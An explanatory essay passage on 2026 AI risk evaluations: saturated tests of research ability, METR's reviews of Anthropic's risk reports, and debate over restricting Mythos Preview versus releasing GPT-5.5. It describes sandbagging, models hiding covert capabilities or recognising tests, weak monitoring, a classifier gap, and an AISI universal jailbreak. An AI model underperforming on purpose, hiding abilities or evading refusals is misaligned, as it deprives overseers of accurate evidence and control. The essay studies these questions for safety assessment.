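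Tests of the ability to do AI research have the same problem. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report still rated the danger from automated research "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security professionals, the company was noticeably less confident than before because its best task-based tests had saturated. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also conclude that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

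When developers run out of tests, they have to rely on other evidence, which can be much worse. For an earlier risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic surveyed how its staff used its models. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said that, with only the report as evidence, it would probably have rejected the company's conclusion of very low risk. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the research in question, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

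The absence of any reported success at automating research with the model is a kind of collective failure among the model's users. It is useful evidence if many people tried hard and would have announced a success, but less useful if the people most likely to succeed worked at companies that would have kept the result private.

The evidence was less reassuring by November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both judgements can be true, since an early warning is meant to come before the danger. But they suggest that a developer whose tests have saturated may pass its own warning point without being able to tell.

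### A safety argument that rested on limited ability

Anthropic's August report also covered misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from this as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight claims behind the rating. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. Later claims concern how likely the models are to be misaligned and how well the company's safeguards would limit the harm.

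Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment that October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

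The review was relatively lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If a model can't carry out a harmful plan, its motives matter much less, so limited ability can support a safety argument even when nobody fully understands the model's aims. Safeguards can also break without anyone noticing. The ai.rud.is commentary mentions that Anthropic had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, which automatically filter dangerous requests.

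An argument that a model is safe because it lacks an ability depends on the model's failures in tests. It stops applying when a more capable model arrives. It also assumes that the model performed as well as it could, which requires its cooperation. A misaligned model might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, so using its poor results to set aside worries about its motives would be circular.

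The argument isn't entirely circular, because a model would need considerable skill to hide an ability consistently in both tests and everyday work. Evidence that models are generally bad at deception therefore gives some support to the rest of the argument. Anthropic nevertheless lists among its limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

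### Two responses to similar results

Anthropic and OpenAI responded differently when their models passed the same simulation. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations. OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 to the public, trained and filtered to refuse worrying requests, and gave vetted users fuller access.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough. AISI had found a universal jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's refusals, in six hours of expert testing. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem and its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks, but AISI could not properly check that version.

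In tests of safeguards, one successful jailbreak shows that a weakness exists, but blocking every known jailbreak doesn't show that no others exist. How reassuring that result is depends on how hard the testers looked for new ones. Transformer objects that companies decide for themselves, and that nothing would stop Anthropic from doing the same. It does not claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous.

### Acting on a pass or waiting for more evidence

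People who want to act on a single pass can point to how quickly the evidence changed in 2026. A demand for broad proof may never be met, because someone can always name a feature of the real world that a simulation left out. The most convincing proof would be a series of successful attacks, but a restriction would then come too late for the victims. Defenders also need time to repair their systems before attackers get the same tools.

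Others worry that people will use a dramatic pass to justify unnecessary restrictions. The simulated network was undefended, so a model that can take it over may be far less effective against a company with ordinary precautions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in remarks quoted by Transformer that "fear-based marketing" was an effective way to justify keeping AI in the hands of a few. He runs a competing company, so he has an interest in the matter too. AISI's independent result shows that Mythos Preview's ability was real, but it doesn't settle how much restriction was justified.

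Restricting a model that can find weaknesses for attackers can also hurt defenders, who could use it to find the weaknesses they have to fix. Transformer reports that central banks and intelligence agencies outside the United States feared that limited access to Mythos had put them at a disadvantage. Even CISA, the American agency that helps protect civilian networks, reportedly lacked access.

A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a needless restriction does 1 unit of harm, and releasing a dangerous model without the restriction does 20. Restricting is then better if the model has more than a 1 ÷ (1 + 20), or about 5%, chance of being dangerous. A 5% probability is far too low to support a claim that the model has an ability, but it can justify a precaution.

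If a rival is about to release an equally capable model, restricting the first one might prevent only a tenth of the harm. The 20 would then become 2, and the required probability would rise to 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or 33%. So people may agree about what a test showed but still disagree about what to do, because they have different views of the consequences of each choice or of what competitors will do. The numbers here are invented, and real estimates would be very uncertain.

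Precautions that take little effort are easier to agree on. AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control who can access their systems and keep good logs, all of which are worth doing even if Mythos Preview is less capable than it appeared in the simulation. Giving defenders advance notice, as the App Store evaluators did with Apple, also takes little effort. Withholding a model for months is a much greater burden, so it is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence first, such as passes on defended networks, and to set a date for reviewing the decision.
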